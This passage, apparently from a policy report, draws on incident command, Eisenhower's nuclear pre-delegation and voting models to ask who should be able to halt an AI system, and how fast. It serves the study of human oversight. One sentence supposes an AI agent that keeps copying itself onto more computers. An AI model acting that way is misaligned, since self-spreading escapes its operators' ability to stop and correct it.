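Even so, team members did not rate their responses as more successful or more effective. The data supported only one of Bailey's 14 hypotheses, that team members would have more training. On its own, training did not correlate significantly with either rating, though it was modestly associated with success in a model that included other factors. Only trust in people outside the command team remained significant for both ratings in the final models.

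Bailey found that responders who said they had more authority to do their jobs tended to rate the response more highly, but this link disappeared from the final models. One respondent described a team that arrived without any delegated authority and needed elected officials' approval to spend money.

These results call for some caution because responders were judging their own work, and people who remember an incident fondly may exaggerate both its success and the trust among those involved. Almost 98 percent said their response had used ICS, so the survey cannot show how ICS compares with a different system. But it weakens the claim that thorough training is what is missing. So do the experiences of the Washington fire crews at the Pentagon and of the California commanders who knew ICS well and still could not keep up with the fires.

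The evidence better supports a more modest defence, that training improves the use of ICS but cannot make up for a crisis that moves too fast or for agencies that do not trust each other. Even if the stronger version were true, it would limit where ICS is useful. Large emergencies draw in organisations that nobody expected, so a system that depends on all of them having trained together will often include some that have not. An AI incident could easily involve a developer, a cloud company and a regulator that have never trained together.

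### How far to trust after-action reports

Most of the evidence on these cases comes from later investigations. Their great strength is that investigators, such as legislative committees, can question dozens of witnesses, obtain logs and recordings, and compare conflicting accounts. Without such work, the public might never have learned that the police and the National Guard each thought the other was running the Superdome.

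Witnesses and agencies also have reputations to protect. Michael Brown called Louisiana's government "dysfunctional" and said that he could not tell who was in charge at its operations centre. The state's coordinating officer, Jeff Smith, replied that this was "just plain bull" and gave the House committee a photograph of himself working beside FEMA's representative. The committee tried to settle the matter by listening to the centre's conference calls. The calls were orderly, but they took place before the storm arrived, so they don't show whether command broke down in the days when that was most likely.

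An agency that writes its own report has even more freedom to choose what to emphasise. Oklahoma's emergency management department called the 1995 bombing "ultimate proof that the Incident Command System works". Yet *Lessons We Don't Learn* (Donahue and Tuohy, 2006) quotes an after-action report on the same bombing which found that the system was weakened early on. The command post had been in three places within the first few hours, and supporting agencies had brought many mobile command posts of their own. Both statements could be true, since a response can start badly and end well, but a reader who saw only one would get the wrong impression.

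Hindsight is another problem because investigators know how an incident ended and can easily pick out the warning that mattered from those that did not. Careful reviewers ask what people could have known at the time. The House committee, for instance, argued that the Department of Homeland Security should have started sending help on the Saturday before Katrina struck, without waiting for requests. That criticism is fairly strong because the National Weather Service had issued serious warnings by then. It is much harder to judge an officer who had only fragments of information and a few seconds to act.

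After-action reports also lack a comparison group. Governments commission them after disasters, but rarely after a commander handles a small fire well or rightly ignores a false alarm. The reports therefore cannot show how often a named commander improves the outcome, or how the same incident would have gone under a committee. The contrasts between Alabama and Louisiana, and between the Virginia and Washington fire crews, are valuable because such comparisons are rare, although the groups in each differed in more than one way.

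Donahue and Tuohy wanted to know whether anyone learns from these reports. They reviewed reports on major incidents from the previous two decades, then spent a day with 11 senior incident managers who had worked on disasters including Katrina, the September 11 attacks and the Oklahoma City bombing. They describe their document review as systematic but informal, and they did not code the texts as Moynihan did. Still, the managers independently named much the same problems that appeared in the reports.

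When the researchers asked what went wrong at every incident, several managers immediately mentioned unclear, competing and isolated commands, and everyone else nodded. One manager said that when people ask who is in charge, the usual answer is "Of what?" A fire chief who had worked on the response to Hurricane Katrina remembered command posts every couple of blocks in New Orleans, with nobody coordinating them.

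The same complaint appears in reports written years apart. A Florida committee that reviewed Hurricane Andrew in 1993 criticised the lack of a single person in charge with a clear chain of command. In 2004 the commission on the September 11 attacks warned that command problems were likely to recur in any emergency of similar scale, and recommended that agencies across the country adopt ICS. The federal government had made ICS mandatory by the time Katrina struck, but the problems recurred. Moynihan found that none of the reviews after Katrina questioned the basic wisdom of the model.

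The managers gave several reasons why agencies do not change. Agencies that compete for money every year find it hard to cooperate in a crisis. They train separately and learn different versions of ICS. The people they send to joint operations centres often lack the authority to make decisions, so the centres cannot settle disputes over scarce resources as intended. An after-action report can describe these problems accurately, but the people who write it usually have no power over the budgets and appointments that cause them.

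Some recent investigations have been better designed. After a wildfire destroyed much of Lahaina, on Maui, and killed 102 people in August 2023, Hawaii's attorney general hired an outside body, the Fire Safety Research Institute, to examine the response. The institute published a detailed timeline in April 2024 and its analysis that September, so readers could study the events before they saw the institute's judgements. The timeline showed that the head of Maui County's emergency management agency was at a conference on another island when the fire broke out, but it could not show whether the evacuation would have gone better if he had been at his post.

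## Nuclear pre-delegation: permission given before the crisis

The supervisor of the Shasta-Trinity signed a standing letter in April so that local commanders could act at once when a fire started in August. President Dwight Eisenhower faced a harder version of the same problem in the 1950s. *A Short Documentary History of U.S. Nuclear Posture during the Cold War* (Burr, 2020) notes that Eisenhower's predecessor, Harry Truman, had reserved decisions about using nuclear weapons for the president, an arrangement that continues today. A surprise attack on Washington could kill the president, or destroy the links that carried his orders, before anyone had ordered a reply. If Soviet leaders believed such an attack would leave American forces without orders, they would have more reason to try it.

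Eisenhower authorized a few senior commanders to use nuclear weapons without asking him, under conditions he approved in advance. The government released much of the authorization's text between 1998 and 2001, so historians can trace how the drafts changed, although officials have blacked out many passages.

### From air defence to retaliation

The first authorisation dealt only with enemy bombers. In February 1955 a panel led by James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, recommended nuclear warheads as the main armament of American air defences. Anti-aircraft weapons often missed, and a nuclear explosion would make up for poor aim. The panel thought there would be too little time to consult the president once bombers appeared, so it called for "advance authority for the instant use of atomic warheads".

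The National Security Archive's *Deployments Had Dangerous Potential Because of Predelegation Arrangements* (2010) explains why the panel considered this fairly safe. The warheads were small and would explode at high altitude. Even if the military fired all of them, their combined power would be about that of one strategic bomb.

Eisenhower granted the authority in April 1956 and meant to keep it secret. But in September 1957 General Earle Partridge, who commanded the air defences, told *U.S. News & World Report* that he could use any weapon he had against hostile aircraft without calling Washington. The Pentagon had approved the interview. Few people reacted until *The New York Times* reported the arrangement a year later. The Pentagon then tightened its ban on discussing it.

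On May 22, 1957, Eisenhower approved a much broader authorisation. It added responses to attacks from the sea and on US forces abroad, and retaliation for a nuclear attack on the continental United States. A week earlier, in *Use of Nuclear Weapons*, State Department officials Smith and Bowie (1957) had advised Secretary of State John Foster Dulles to accept that the head of Strategic Air Command, which controlled the long-range bombers, could act if an attack cut communications with the president.

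Before the new authorisation could take effect, the Defense Department had to write detailed instructions, the State Department had to agree to them and the president had to approve them, as James Lay, the executive secretary of the National Security Council, explained in a September 1958 analysis (Lay, in *Memorandum From Lay to Gray*). The process took about two and a half years, partly because Eisenhower kept sending the drafts back.

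*First Declassification of Eisenhower's Instructions to Commanders Predelegating Nuclear Weapons Use, 1959-1960* (Burr, 2001) describes a June 1958 meeting at which Eisenhower said that giving the authority to a "local commander would be getting pretty far out". He also accepted that a fast response might require more delegation. Dulles worried that allied governments would learn of the instructions and try to restrict the weapons or expel American forces. Eisenhower replied that only six or seven commanders would read them, and that each would have to certify that nobody else had seen them.

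That December Eisenhower asked his officials whether a commander would decide, if an enemy submarine fired two torpedoes into an aircraft carrier, that he had to destroy targets on land to protect the rest of the fleet. Eisenhower also said he did not want anyone to launch a major attack over an incident like that of the *Panay*, an American gunboat that Japanese aircraft sank in China in 1937. According to the State Department's *Memorandum of Conference with the President*, the officials assured him that the document set out only principles and that separate instructions to each commander would deal with such cases. Eisenhower kept the document to study it.

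He approved the instructions in late 1959. He also asked Thomas Gates, the deputy secretary of defense, to meet the commanders and make sure they were of "one mind" about what the instructions meant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, addressed a version to each "Authorizing Commander", including the heads of Strategic Air Command, European Command and Atlantic Command.

### The limits, clause by clause

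The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, SAC* reproduces the instructions to the head of Strategic Air Command. The first limit was that a commander could act only when "the urgency of time and circumstances clearly does not permit" a decision by the president or a successor. This wording covers a president who is dead or out of reach, and also one who can be reached but could not decide in time. The rule for retaliation was narrower, and a commander could act without an order only if immediate communication had become impossible.

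The commander of Atlantic forces had to identify every possible means of communication in advance and be ready to use it. He could assume that an enemy had attacked the United States only after establishing that communication was impossible, according to the State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Atlantic*. This rule allowed him to treat silence as evidence of war, though a severe enough technical failure could also cause it. Eisenhower had wanted commanders to know "in fact" that a nuclear attack had taken place, and the instructions to Strategic Air Command required them to authenticate it by procedures he had approved. The government still withholds most of the passage that might explain how the Atlantic rule met that standard.

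The instructions also defined an attack as "a major hostile assault" that posed an immediate and vital military threat to the United States or to major US forces. According to the National Security Archive's (2001) summary, an assault on American forces abroad counted only if its evident aim was to make them militarily ineffective.

Lay found that the 1958 draft's examples of an attack were looser than its definition. One example was a single submarine trying to slip into a major American port. Commanders could also presume that an unidentified submarine or aircraft that joined an attack was Soviet or Chinese. Lay asked whether it might belong to a Middle Eastern country instead.

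If a non-nuclear attack by Soviet-bloc armies overran American troops in West Germany, the head of European Command could also use nuclear weapons first. Burr notes that Eisenhower had reservations about allowing this but that it fitted his view of deterrence.

A third set of limits restricted how much force a commander could use. Wellerstein (2020), in *Authorization for the Expenditure of Nuclear Weapons*, quotes a February 1957 draft that limited commanders to the number and size of weapons necessary and to the military targets they had to strike. In the December 1958 meeting, Gordon Gray, Eisenhower's national security adviser, said that a reply to an attack on forces overseas would be only large enough to remove the local threat. Commanders could not automatically strike Soviet territory unless the enemy had also attacked the United States.

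Lay saw another gap in the draft, which let commanders hit all parts of an attacking force, including those inside Soviet or Chinese territory. He warned that with long-range weapons, this kind of defence might amount to retaliation.

Commanders also had to respect agreements with the countries where their forces were based. The State Department's *Memorandum From JCS to Commander in Chief, Europe* applies this condition both to defending American troops and to retaliating from friendly territory. The Atlantic commander had to warn bomber crews that he might recall them before they reached their targets, but a ballistic missile could not be recalled after launch.

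Eisenhower was especially concerned about mistakes, and he tightened the wording of several drafts to prevent them. The instructions required each commander to make sure that nobody assumed the authority "through accident or misinformation". But a commander who had lost contact with Washington would have to judge alone whether reports of an attack were true, and therefore whether he had any authority to act. A fire officer can also misjudge whether there is a gas leak, but much less is at stake.

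The 1957 draft required commanders to report any use of nuclear weapons to the president immediately. A report might let the president prevent further use. It would also tend to end the commander's independent authority, because that authority lasted "only until it is possible to communicate with the President" or a successor.

This expiry clause is unusually good because the authority ended as soon as the reason for it did. But the clause applied only to a commander's use of the authority in a crisis, and the instructions themselves stayed in force across presidencies until somebody replaced them.

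Eisenhower also limited who could hold the authority. The 1957 authorisation let it pass down to commanders of field armies, fleets and air forces, but no lower. By December 1958 he wanted even those transfers to require his specific approval. The National Security Archive gives the example of the commander of the Seventh Army in Europe, who could not receive the authority without that approval.

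### What Kennedy and Johnson changed

On January 19, 1961, the day before John F. Kennedy took office, Eisenhower and his aide Andrew Goodpaster showed him the book of advance authorisations. Less than two weeks later McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, warned Kennedy that a subordinate who faced a large Russian military action and could not reach the president might start a nuclear war "on his own initiative". Kennedy left the instructions in place.

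The defence secretary, Robert McNamara, also had doubts. In January 1963 he told other officials that a commander might mistake an accidental launch or explosion for an all-out attack, and that only the president should decide on a response. Yet in March 1964 he recommended that President Lyndon Johnson approve an updated version, which Johnson understood to be "basically the same" as Eisenhower's. The National Security Archive's *First Documented Evidence That U.S. Presidents Predelegated Nuclear Weapons Release Authority* (1998) records both positions but does not explain why McNamara recommended approval despite his earlier doubts.

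The discussion that March also exposed confusion about succession. According to a military aide's notes, commanders who could not reach the president would turn to the vice president, and if there was no vice president, McNamara would have the power. Johnson had no vice president at the time, and the law placed the Speaker of the House next in line. *U.S. Had Plans for "Full Nuclear Response" In Event President Killed* (Burr, 2012) suggests that Johnson's advisers were thinking of the military chain of command, which runs from the president to the secretary of defense. In an actual attack, a commander might have had to choose between a Speaker and a defense secretary who each believed they were in charge.

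Bundy summarised the 1964 instructions for Johnson that September. They covered four situations, shown in the table.

| Situation | Contact with the president | Permitted response |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear attack on the US through air or space | Not required if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Nuclear weapons against military targets in the air or at sea |
| Imminent missile attack on the US from the sea | Not required if the delay would make it impossible to stop the attack | Nuclear weapons against military targets in the air or at sea |
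| Nuclear attack that has struck the US | Commander must make every effort | Strategic attack on the Soviet Union |
| Major assault on major US forces at sea or abroad | Commander must make every effort that is consistent with preserving the command | Attack on the hostile forces, but not on the Soviet Union itself |

Commanders had more freedom in the cases in the first two rows because the explosions would be high in the atmosphere or out at sea. *Memorandum From the President's Special Assistant for National Security Affairs (Bundy)* attributes this to Eisenhower's belief that using nuclear weapons was a much less serious decision if they would hit only military forces. Commanders had to do less before acting when a mistake would cause less damage.

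Bundy wrote the summary because pre-delegation had become an issue in the presidential election. The Republican candidate, Barry Goldwater, had spoken about it, and Johnson had replied in a speech in Seattle that he alone controlled the use of nuclear weapons. Bundy told Johnson this was inaccurate and open "to the charge of deception". He advised him to acknowledge that instructions existed for special situations, but Johnson did not correct the record.

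Four years later Johnson's advisers decided that the instructions were unsafe. On October 14, 1968, the defence secretary, Clark Clifford, told him that if an enemy attacked the United States and the president was dead or missing, the existing orders called for a full nuclear response against both the Soviet Union and China, even if the attack was an accident or one of the two countries had no part in it. The National Security Archive's *Notes of the President's Meeting* (1968) lists the changes Clifford proposed. Under his proposals, commanders could make a limited response against one country, and they would answer a conventional attack with conventional weapons. They would also receive two documents instead of one, the second a summary of nuclear agreements with other countries.

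Walt Rostow, who had succeeded Bundy, said, "This was dangerous." The service chiefs at the meeting agreed, and Johnson approved the changes the next day.

These orders are hard to reconcile with Bundy's summary, in which retaliation was permitted only against the Soviet Union. Burr could not establish which war plan Clifford meant. The military's first integrated nuclear war plan, from 1960, had treated the Soviet bloc and China as a single set of targets, so even a commander who used the authority carefully may have been able to order only an enormous attack. If so, officials had paid far more attention to drafting the permission than to the plan it would set in motion.

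It is unclear what happened to pre-delegation afterwards. Research by Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a scholar of nuclear command, indicates that it lasted until at least the late 1980s. In 1998 unnamed sources told the Los Angeles Times that parts of it still existed (*Ike Delegated Approval for Nuclear Strike, Files Show*).

### The always/never dilemma and coded locks

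Most scholars now call Eisenhower's problem the always/never dilemma, a term from the political scientist Peter Feaver. Narang (2020) writes that states need their nuclear weapons "to always be useable when they want them to be", and never otherwise. Specialists call the means of ensuring use "positive control" and the means of preventing it "negative control".

Many measures that help ensure retaliation make mistaken launches harder to prevent, and vice versa. If a president gives ten commanders permission to fire, an enemy can no longer prevent retaliation by killing the president, but ten more people might fire by mistake. Withdrawing permission reduces that risk but makes the president a more tempting target. Feaver (2017) told a Senate committee that this dilemma has no simple solution and that any fix may have unintended effects.

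Eisenhower's advisers had argued about the same trade-off in 1958. Eisenhower said he sensed an "increasing lack of control" over weapons spread among distant bases. General Nathan Twining, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, agreed that spreading them out reduced control but said that weapons stored elsewhere might not reach a commander in time.

Narang distinguishes assertive systems, in which political leaders keep tight control, from delegative ones, in which commanders have more control. War on the Rocks notes that countries can switch between the two as their fear of a sudden attack rises or falls. *Understanding Cyber Conflict* adds a third demand to "always" and "never", that civilians should control nuclear weapons far more closely than conventional ones. A general who obeys every rule for using a nuclear weapon may satisfy the first two demands but still make a decision that voters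 expected an elected president to make.

Permissive action links eased part of this conflict. They are locks that keep a nuclear weapon from working until someone enters the right code. Before them, a president who sent a weapon to a distant base had to rely on guards and discipline to prevent its use. The locks allowed the base to hold the weapon while someone else held the code.

The President and the Bomb's *Atomic Stockpiles Memorandum* describes a July 1961 State Department analysis that supported an "interlock" device to safeguard nuclear stockpiles. According to papers in The President and the Bomb's *Document Library*, a June 1962 memorandum dealt with locks for weapons in NATO, the lock project received the highest national priority in March 1963, and by August officials were considering locks for US-based Minuteman missiles.

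A lock also changes what pre-delegation requires, because a commander with permission but no code cannot use the weapon. The president must either give the commander the code in advance or arrange a way for the commander to get it after Washington is destroyed. Once the commander has the code, the lock can no longer prevent the commander from using the weapon, though it still stops a thief or a rogue sergeant.

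Officers who cared most that the weapons would always work when ordered had reasons to dislike the locks. Blair later wrote that for years Strategic Air Command had set a code for its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros so that the code would not delay a launch. The Air Force denied this. American ballistic-missile submarines had no such locks during the Cold War and relied mainly on procedures that required several crew members to act together.

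### British letters and a Soviet command rocket

Britain addresses the same problem with sealed letters. Each new prime minister writes one by hand to the commander of each of the country's four ballistic-missile submarines. A commander opens the letter only after concluding that an attack has destroyed the British government and that neither the prime minister nor a chosen deputy can give an order. The historian Peter Hennessy has reported that one of the checks is whether BBC Radio 4 is still broadcasting.

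According to Hennessy and others, the prime minister's options include ordering the commander to retaliate or not to retaliate, leaving the decision to the commander, and placing the submarine under an ally's command. Eisenhower's instructions set limits within which an officer could decide, whereas a letter of last resort can contain the decision itself, which an elected leader made calmly and in advance, knowing nothing about the particular attack.

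The letters have a clearer expiry than the American instructions did. When a prime minister leaves office, officials destroy the letters unopened, and the successor must write new ones. Kennedy could keep Eisenhower's instructions in force by doing nothing. But destroying the letters means nobody can check whether a former prime minister's orders were clear, lawful or sensible.

The Soviet Union's Perimeter system entered service in 1985. According to the journalist David Hoffman's *The Dead Hand*, leaders who feared an attack could activate it. Sensors would then look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory, while other equipment checked whether the military leadership could still communicate. If there had been explosions and the leadership could no longer communicate, a few duty officers in a protected bunker could launch rockets that would fly across the country and transmit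 firing orders to the surviving missiles.

Hoffman, drawing on interviews with people who had worked on Soviet command systems, concluded that Soviet planners considered making Perimeter fully automatic, as writers have often described it, but left the final step to officers in a bunker. It is less clear how much freedom those officers had, because their orders might have told them to launch whenever the conditions held. Perimeter's sensors also had to detect both explosions and a loss of contact, whereas the Atlantic commander's instructions allowed him to infer an attack from the loss of contact.

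A leader who trusts such a system also has less reason to fire early. If Soviet leaders received an uncertain warning, they could activate Perimeter and wait, knowing that their forces could still retaliate if the leaders were killed. Supporters of pre-delegation can make the same argument, since a president who fears that nobody else can retaliate may feel pressed to launch before knowing whether the warning is real.

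### Delegated use in the Cuban crisis

Pre-delegation came closest to a test during the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962. American air-defence forces had advance permission to use nuclear weapons. Their commander, General John Gerhart, sent extra missiles to Florida to guard against Soviet bombers based in Cuba, but found that the rules there allowed only conventional warheads. He asked the Joint Chiefs whether these rules changed his authority, and pointed out that most of his Nike-Hercules anti-aircraft units elsewhere had no conventional warheads.

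The Joint Chiefs confirmed that defences around Florida were to stay non-nuclear, but said Gerhart could use nuclear weapons if a "pattern of actions elsewhere" indicated an attack. The next day a general in their war room asked whether the sites really had so few conventional warheads, and was told that 34 sites had two each. But the missiles on their way to Florida all had conventional warheads.

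The historian Christopher Bright, who studied these records, argues that senior officials had wanted a conventional defence without realising how far their plans depended on nuclear weapons. The Joint Chiefs narrowed a standing permission during a crisis, but they left an exception that required Gerhart to interpret events far from Florida. They also did not learn what weapons their forces had until he raised the matter.

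The Soviet case is more disputed. Soviet forces in Cuba had short-range nuclear weapons, and in 1992 General Anatoly Gribkov, who had helped plan the deployment, said that the local commander, Issa Pliyev, could have used them against an American invasion without asking Moscow. Historians later found a draft order giving him this authority, but the defence minister had not signed it. During the crisis, Moscow ordered Pliyev not to use nuclear weapons without its permission. Historians still disagree about whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had earlier authorised Pliyev orally, and about whether Pliyev's officers would have obeyed the ban during an invasion.

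In a better-known incident at sea on October 27, American ships dropped small explosive charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, unaware that it carried a nuclear torpedo. Vadim Orlov, an intelligence officer on board, recalled decades later that the captain, Valentin Savitsky, could not contact Moscow, thought war might have begun, and ordered the crew to prepare the torpedo. In Orlov's account, Savitsky calmed down after talking to other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, the submarine brigade's chief of staff.

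Other Soviet submariners doubted that Savitsky gave such an order. Accounts also differ on whether he needed Arkhipov's consent and on what the captains' instructions allowed if they were attacked. The popular story that one man's veto prevented a nuclear war is therefore less certain than it sounds. It is much clearer that a crew with a nuclear weapon was out of contact with Moscow and hearing explosions, which is very close to the conditions Eisenhower's drafters worried about.

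### What the nuclear record can and cannot support

No American commander ever used this authority in war, so nobody knows how well the limits would have worked. They might have worked because the drafters had anticipated the obvious mistakes, but an exhausted officer who had lost contact with Washington might have read "major assault" broadly. The absence of an unauthorised launch does not settle this, because the United States never suffered the kind of attack for which Eisenhower granted the authority.

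Secrecy also kept many people who might have found flaws from examining the arrangements. Partridge's interview had made the air defence arrangements partly public, but scholars did not learn of the broader instructions until the early 1980s. In *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons* (1975), the Congressional Research Service told a House committee that the president's authority could be delegated, while the instructions that had delegated it were still secret. According to Burr, even the officials who wrote top-secret studies of weaknesses in nuclear command could not discuss them freely.

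There was a case for some of this secrecy, because an enemy who knew which commanders could retaliate, and under what conditions, might try to kill them too or stay just below the threshold. But that does not explain why Congress could not examine the limits in private. In his memorandum, Lay identified several loopholes in a draft that two departments had already approved, which shows how useful a second reader could be. The order to attack both the Soviet Union and China remained in place until 1968.

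The model also fits AI imperfectly because Eisenhower was authorising an irreversible act of force, while most AI proposals concern stopping something. A rule strict enough for a nuclear strike could be far too slow for cutting an AI agent off from the internet for an hour. Eisenhower's commanders gained most of their authority only when they could not reach the person who normally decided. In an AI incident, the chief executive, the board and the regulator may all be reachable, and the delay may come from their failure to agree. A clause that takes effect when contact is lost would not help with that, so whoever drafts a grant of authority over AI would have to specify how long a disagreement may last before one person can act.

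## One decision-maker or a group: speed, error and automatic cut-offs

How long a disagreement should last before one person may act depends on what a group gains by taking its time. The gain is usually said to be accuracy, since five people may catch a mistake that one would make. A decision about a halt order can be wrong in two ways: it can leave a harmful system running (a missed emergency) or halt a system that was doing no harm (a false alarm).

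A single accuracy figure can hide missed emergencies. If 10 out of 100 alarms are genuine, an official who ignores every alarm is right 90 times but misses all 10 emergencies.

### When a majority is more accurate than one person

The best-known argument for group decisions is the jury theorem, which the French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a modern version, in which a group chooses between two options, one of them correct. If every member has the same better-than-even chance of being right, and members make errors independently, then a majority vote becomes more accurate as the group grows, and is almost certain to be right once the group is large enough.

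Suppose five judges are each independently right 70 percent of the time. The chance that exactly three are right is 10 × 0.7³ × 0.3², or about 31 percent, because there are ten ways to pick the three. The chance is 36 percent for exactly four and 17 percent for all five, so the majority is right about 84 percent of the time.

Independence is the hardest condition to meet. It requires that one judge's mistake not change the probability that another is mistaken. A secret ballot cannot guarantee this, because judges who never speak to each other may still have heard the same lying witness. The encyclopedia lists other influences that judges may share, such as concepts and methods, or a hot and noisy room. Such influences usually push everyone's errors in the same direction.

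If executives at an AI company all rely on one faulty dashboard, each of them may be right only 40 percent of the time. A majority vote of five would then be right just 32 percent of the time, which is worse than letting one of them decide. Under more realistic versions of the Condorcet jury theorem, a larger group still does better on average, but its accuracy levels off at a level that depends on how often the evidence is misleading.

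Members may also copy one another. If four people always vote with the chief executive, the group is only as accurate as the chief executive. Unequal ability can also make a group less accurate than its best member. If an engineer who is right 90 percent of the time joins four managers who are each right 60 percent of the time, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time, even if all their errors are independent. The company would do better to let the engineer decide.

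### How many people it should take to halt a system

A group also needs a voting rule, and the rule affects which kind of mistake the group makes. *The Architecture of Economic Systems* (Sah and Stiglitz, 1984) compares two ways of screening business projects. In a "polyarchy", a project goes ahead if either of two screeners approves it. In a "hierarchy", the second screener sees only the projects the first has approved, and both must say yes. Polyarchies accept more bad projects, while hierarchies reject more good ones.

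The same reasoning applies if the "project" is a halt order. Suppose two people would each independently approve 70 percent of justified halts and 30 percent of needless ones. If either can order a halt, they will halt the system in 91 percent of real emergencies and 51 percent of false alarms. If both must agree, the figures drop to 49 percent and 9 percent. A company works like a hierarchy when an engineer's request to halt a model needs approval from a manager and then an executive.

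Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, went on to study committees, where every member evaluates a project and it is approved if enough of them vote yes. They found that a simple majority is best when members are equally prone to both kinds of error and accepting every project would, on average, break even. If the projects are better than that, the committee should require fewer votes. For halt orders, this means that a minority should be able to stop a system when missed emergencies are common or harmful enough to outweigh needless halts. They also note that a hierarchy tends to be slowest because its members evaluate projects one after another.

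The table shows how much the rule matters when five people each make either kind of mistake 5 percent of the time, independently of one another.

| Votes needed to halt | Chance of a needless halt in a false alarm | Chance of missing a real emergency |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 23% | Less than one in a million |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| All five | Less than one in a million | 23% |

The 23 percent for needless halts comes from 1 − 0.95⁵, the chance that at least one of the five is wrong. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (2016). It arises even if everyone is unbiased and wants the best for everyone. The jury theorem relies on errors cancelling out in a vote, but when anyone can act alone, the person with the most extreme opinion decides. The reverse happens when everyone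 has a veto, so a group that needs all five votes misses 23 percent of emergencies.

Bostrom and his co-authors suggest several remedies, including a majority vote and giving the decision to one person. They show that even an arbitrary choice of person, such as the tallest member, removes the group's bias towards acting. In the example above, naming one person would cut needless halts from 23 percent to 5 percent but raise missed emergencies to 5 percent.

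They also suggest that people who can act alone should demand stronger evidence when many others could act too. That makes sense if the others have looked at the problem and decided against acting, but in an emergency they may not have looked. The riders who passed the man on the Somerville escalator would have been wrong to treat one another's inaction as evidence that he was fine.

Bostrom and colleagues raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg as an objection to their own advice. He leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful dissenters better than unsuccessful ones, but they accept that more deference would make things worse where people are already too reluctant to act alone. That may well be true of an AI company,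 where halting a popular product costs money immediately and could damage the career of whoever ordered it. Letting any one of several people order a halt could offset some of that pressure.

### A worked example

This example uses invented figures to show how speed and accuracy trade off. An alarm goes off with a 30 percent chance of being genuine. If it is genuine, the system does $1 million of harm an hour until someone halts it. If it isn't, a halt costs $200,000 an hour in lost service. Both costs end at hour 24, when everyone learns whether the alarm was genuine.

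One person who is right 70 percent of the time can decide after 15 minutes. Five other people, each equally accurate and making independent errors, can vote after six hours. As in the jury example, their majority is right about 83.7 percent of the time.

If the person decides alone, a genuine emergency always causes $0.25 million of harm in the first 15 minutes. The person then has a 30 percent chance of failing to halt the system, in which case the harm continues for another 23.75 hours. The average cost of a genuine emergency, in millions of dollars, is 0.25 + 0.3 × 23.75, or about 7.4. A false alarm costs an average of 0.3 × 23.75 × 0.2, or about 1.4. Weighted by probability, the overall average is 0.3 × 7.4 + 0.7 × 1.4, or about $3.2 million.

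If the group decides alone, a genuine emergency does harm for six hours, and for another 18 if the majority is wrong. The expected cost is 6 + 0.163 × 18, or about $8.9 million. For a false alarm, it is 0.163 × 18 × 0.2, or about $0.6 million.

In the third arrangement, the person decides at 15 minutes and the group confirms or reverses it at hour 6. The person's mistakes now last at most 5.75 hours, so a real emergency costs 0.25 + 0.3 × 5.75 + 0.163 × 18, or about $4.9 million.

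| Arrangement | Genuine emergency | False alarm | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person alone, at 15 minutes | $7.4m | $1.4m | $3.2m |
| Group alone, at hour 6 | $8.9m | $0.6m | $3.1m |
| Person first, then group at hour 6 | $4.9m | $0.9m | $2.1m |

The first two arrangements are so close that small changes reverse which one does better. The person alone does better if they are right 72 percent of the time instead of 70, if the group needs seven hours instead of six, or if the harm exceeds about $1.25 million an hour.

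But the group could respond to greater harm by changing its voting rule. If harm accrues at $2 million an hour, relying on one person costs $5.4 million and relying on a majority vote costs $5.8 million. If two of five votes are enough to halt the system, the group's cost falls to $5.1 million, even though it still waits six hours.

Letting the person act first and the group review the decision has a larger advantage, but it depends on the group being more accurate than the person. If the members all share the same blind spot, or endorse whatever the person did, the cost goes back up to $3.2 million, the same as without a review.

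If the group could vote after one hour, relying on the group alone would cost about $2 million, and letting the person act first would save only about $0.1 million. A company that can convene a competent group that quickly therefore has much less need for a single decision-maker.

The reliability of the alarm also matters. If only one alarm in ten is real, relying on the person alone costs $2 million and relying on the group alone costs $1.4 million. Letting the person act first saves less than $0.1 million compared with the group alone.

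The example leaves out at least two things that matter in practice. The harm may grow over time, for instance if an AI agent keeps copying itself to more computers, and an early decision is then more valuable. The evidence may also improve between minute 15 and hour 6, which makes the group's review more valuable.

### When a halt can be undone

Letting one person act first works well in the example because the group can restart a system that the person halted by mistake. This is often realistic for software, since engineers who shut down an AI model can normally restart it from stored files. But they can't recall stolen data that someone has published, and they may not be able to recover a payment that has passed through several accounts.

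Bostrom and colleagues note that the unilateralist's curse is milder when people can undo an action. It remains a problem because undoing an action takes effort, and people who disagree may keep reversing each other.

A halt is harder to undo when other people depend on the system. Suppose a hospital relies on an AI system to flag brain bleeds on scans. If someone halts it overnight, a patient may go untreated for several hours, and restarting the system in the morning won't help that patient. If a power company uses AI to balance supply and demand, a sudden halt could contribute to a blackout, and engineers may need many hours to restore electricity.

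In such cases it can be better to wait for the group. In the example, letting the person act first is better as long as a needless halt costs less per hour than the harm it is meant to prevent. If a needless halt cost $2 million an hour, letting the person act first would cost $8.0 million, compared with $6.8 million for the group alone.

Preparation can reduce the harm a halt causes. A hospital might keep a radiologist on call and practise working without the AI system. A developer might set up a way to suspend a model's access to the internet while leaving the scan-reading service running. Whoever holds the authority needs to know about such options beforehand, because it takes time to find out who depends on a system.

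### Knight Capital

In some incidents, even 15 minutes is too long. Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On August 1, 2012, a fault in its software sent millions of unintended orders to the stock market in about 45 minutes, and Knight lost more than $460 million, according to *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets. Knight settled without admitting or denying most of the findings.

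In late July, Knight had installed new code on the servers that sent out its orders. A technician missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked. That server still held old code for a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused a setting that had once switched on the old feature, so when customers' orders arrived with that setting, the missed server ran the old code.

The old feature originally counted completed trades and stopped when an order was filled. Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the feature. The eighth server therefore kept buying and selling, and turned 212 customer orders into about four million trades.

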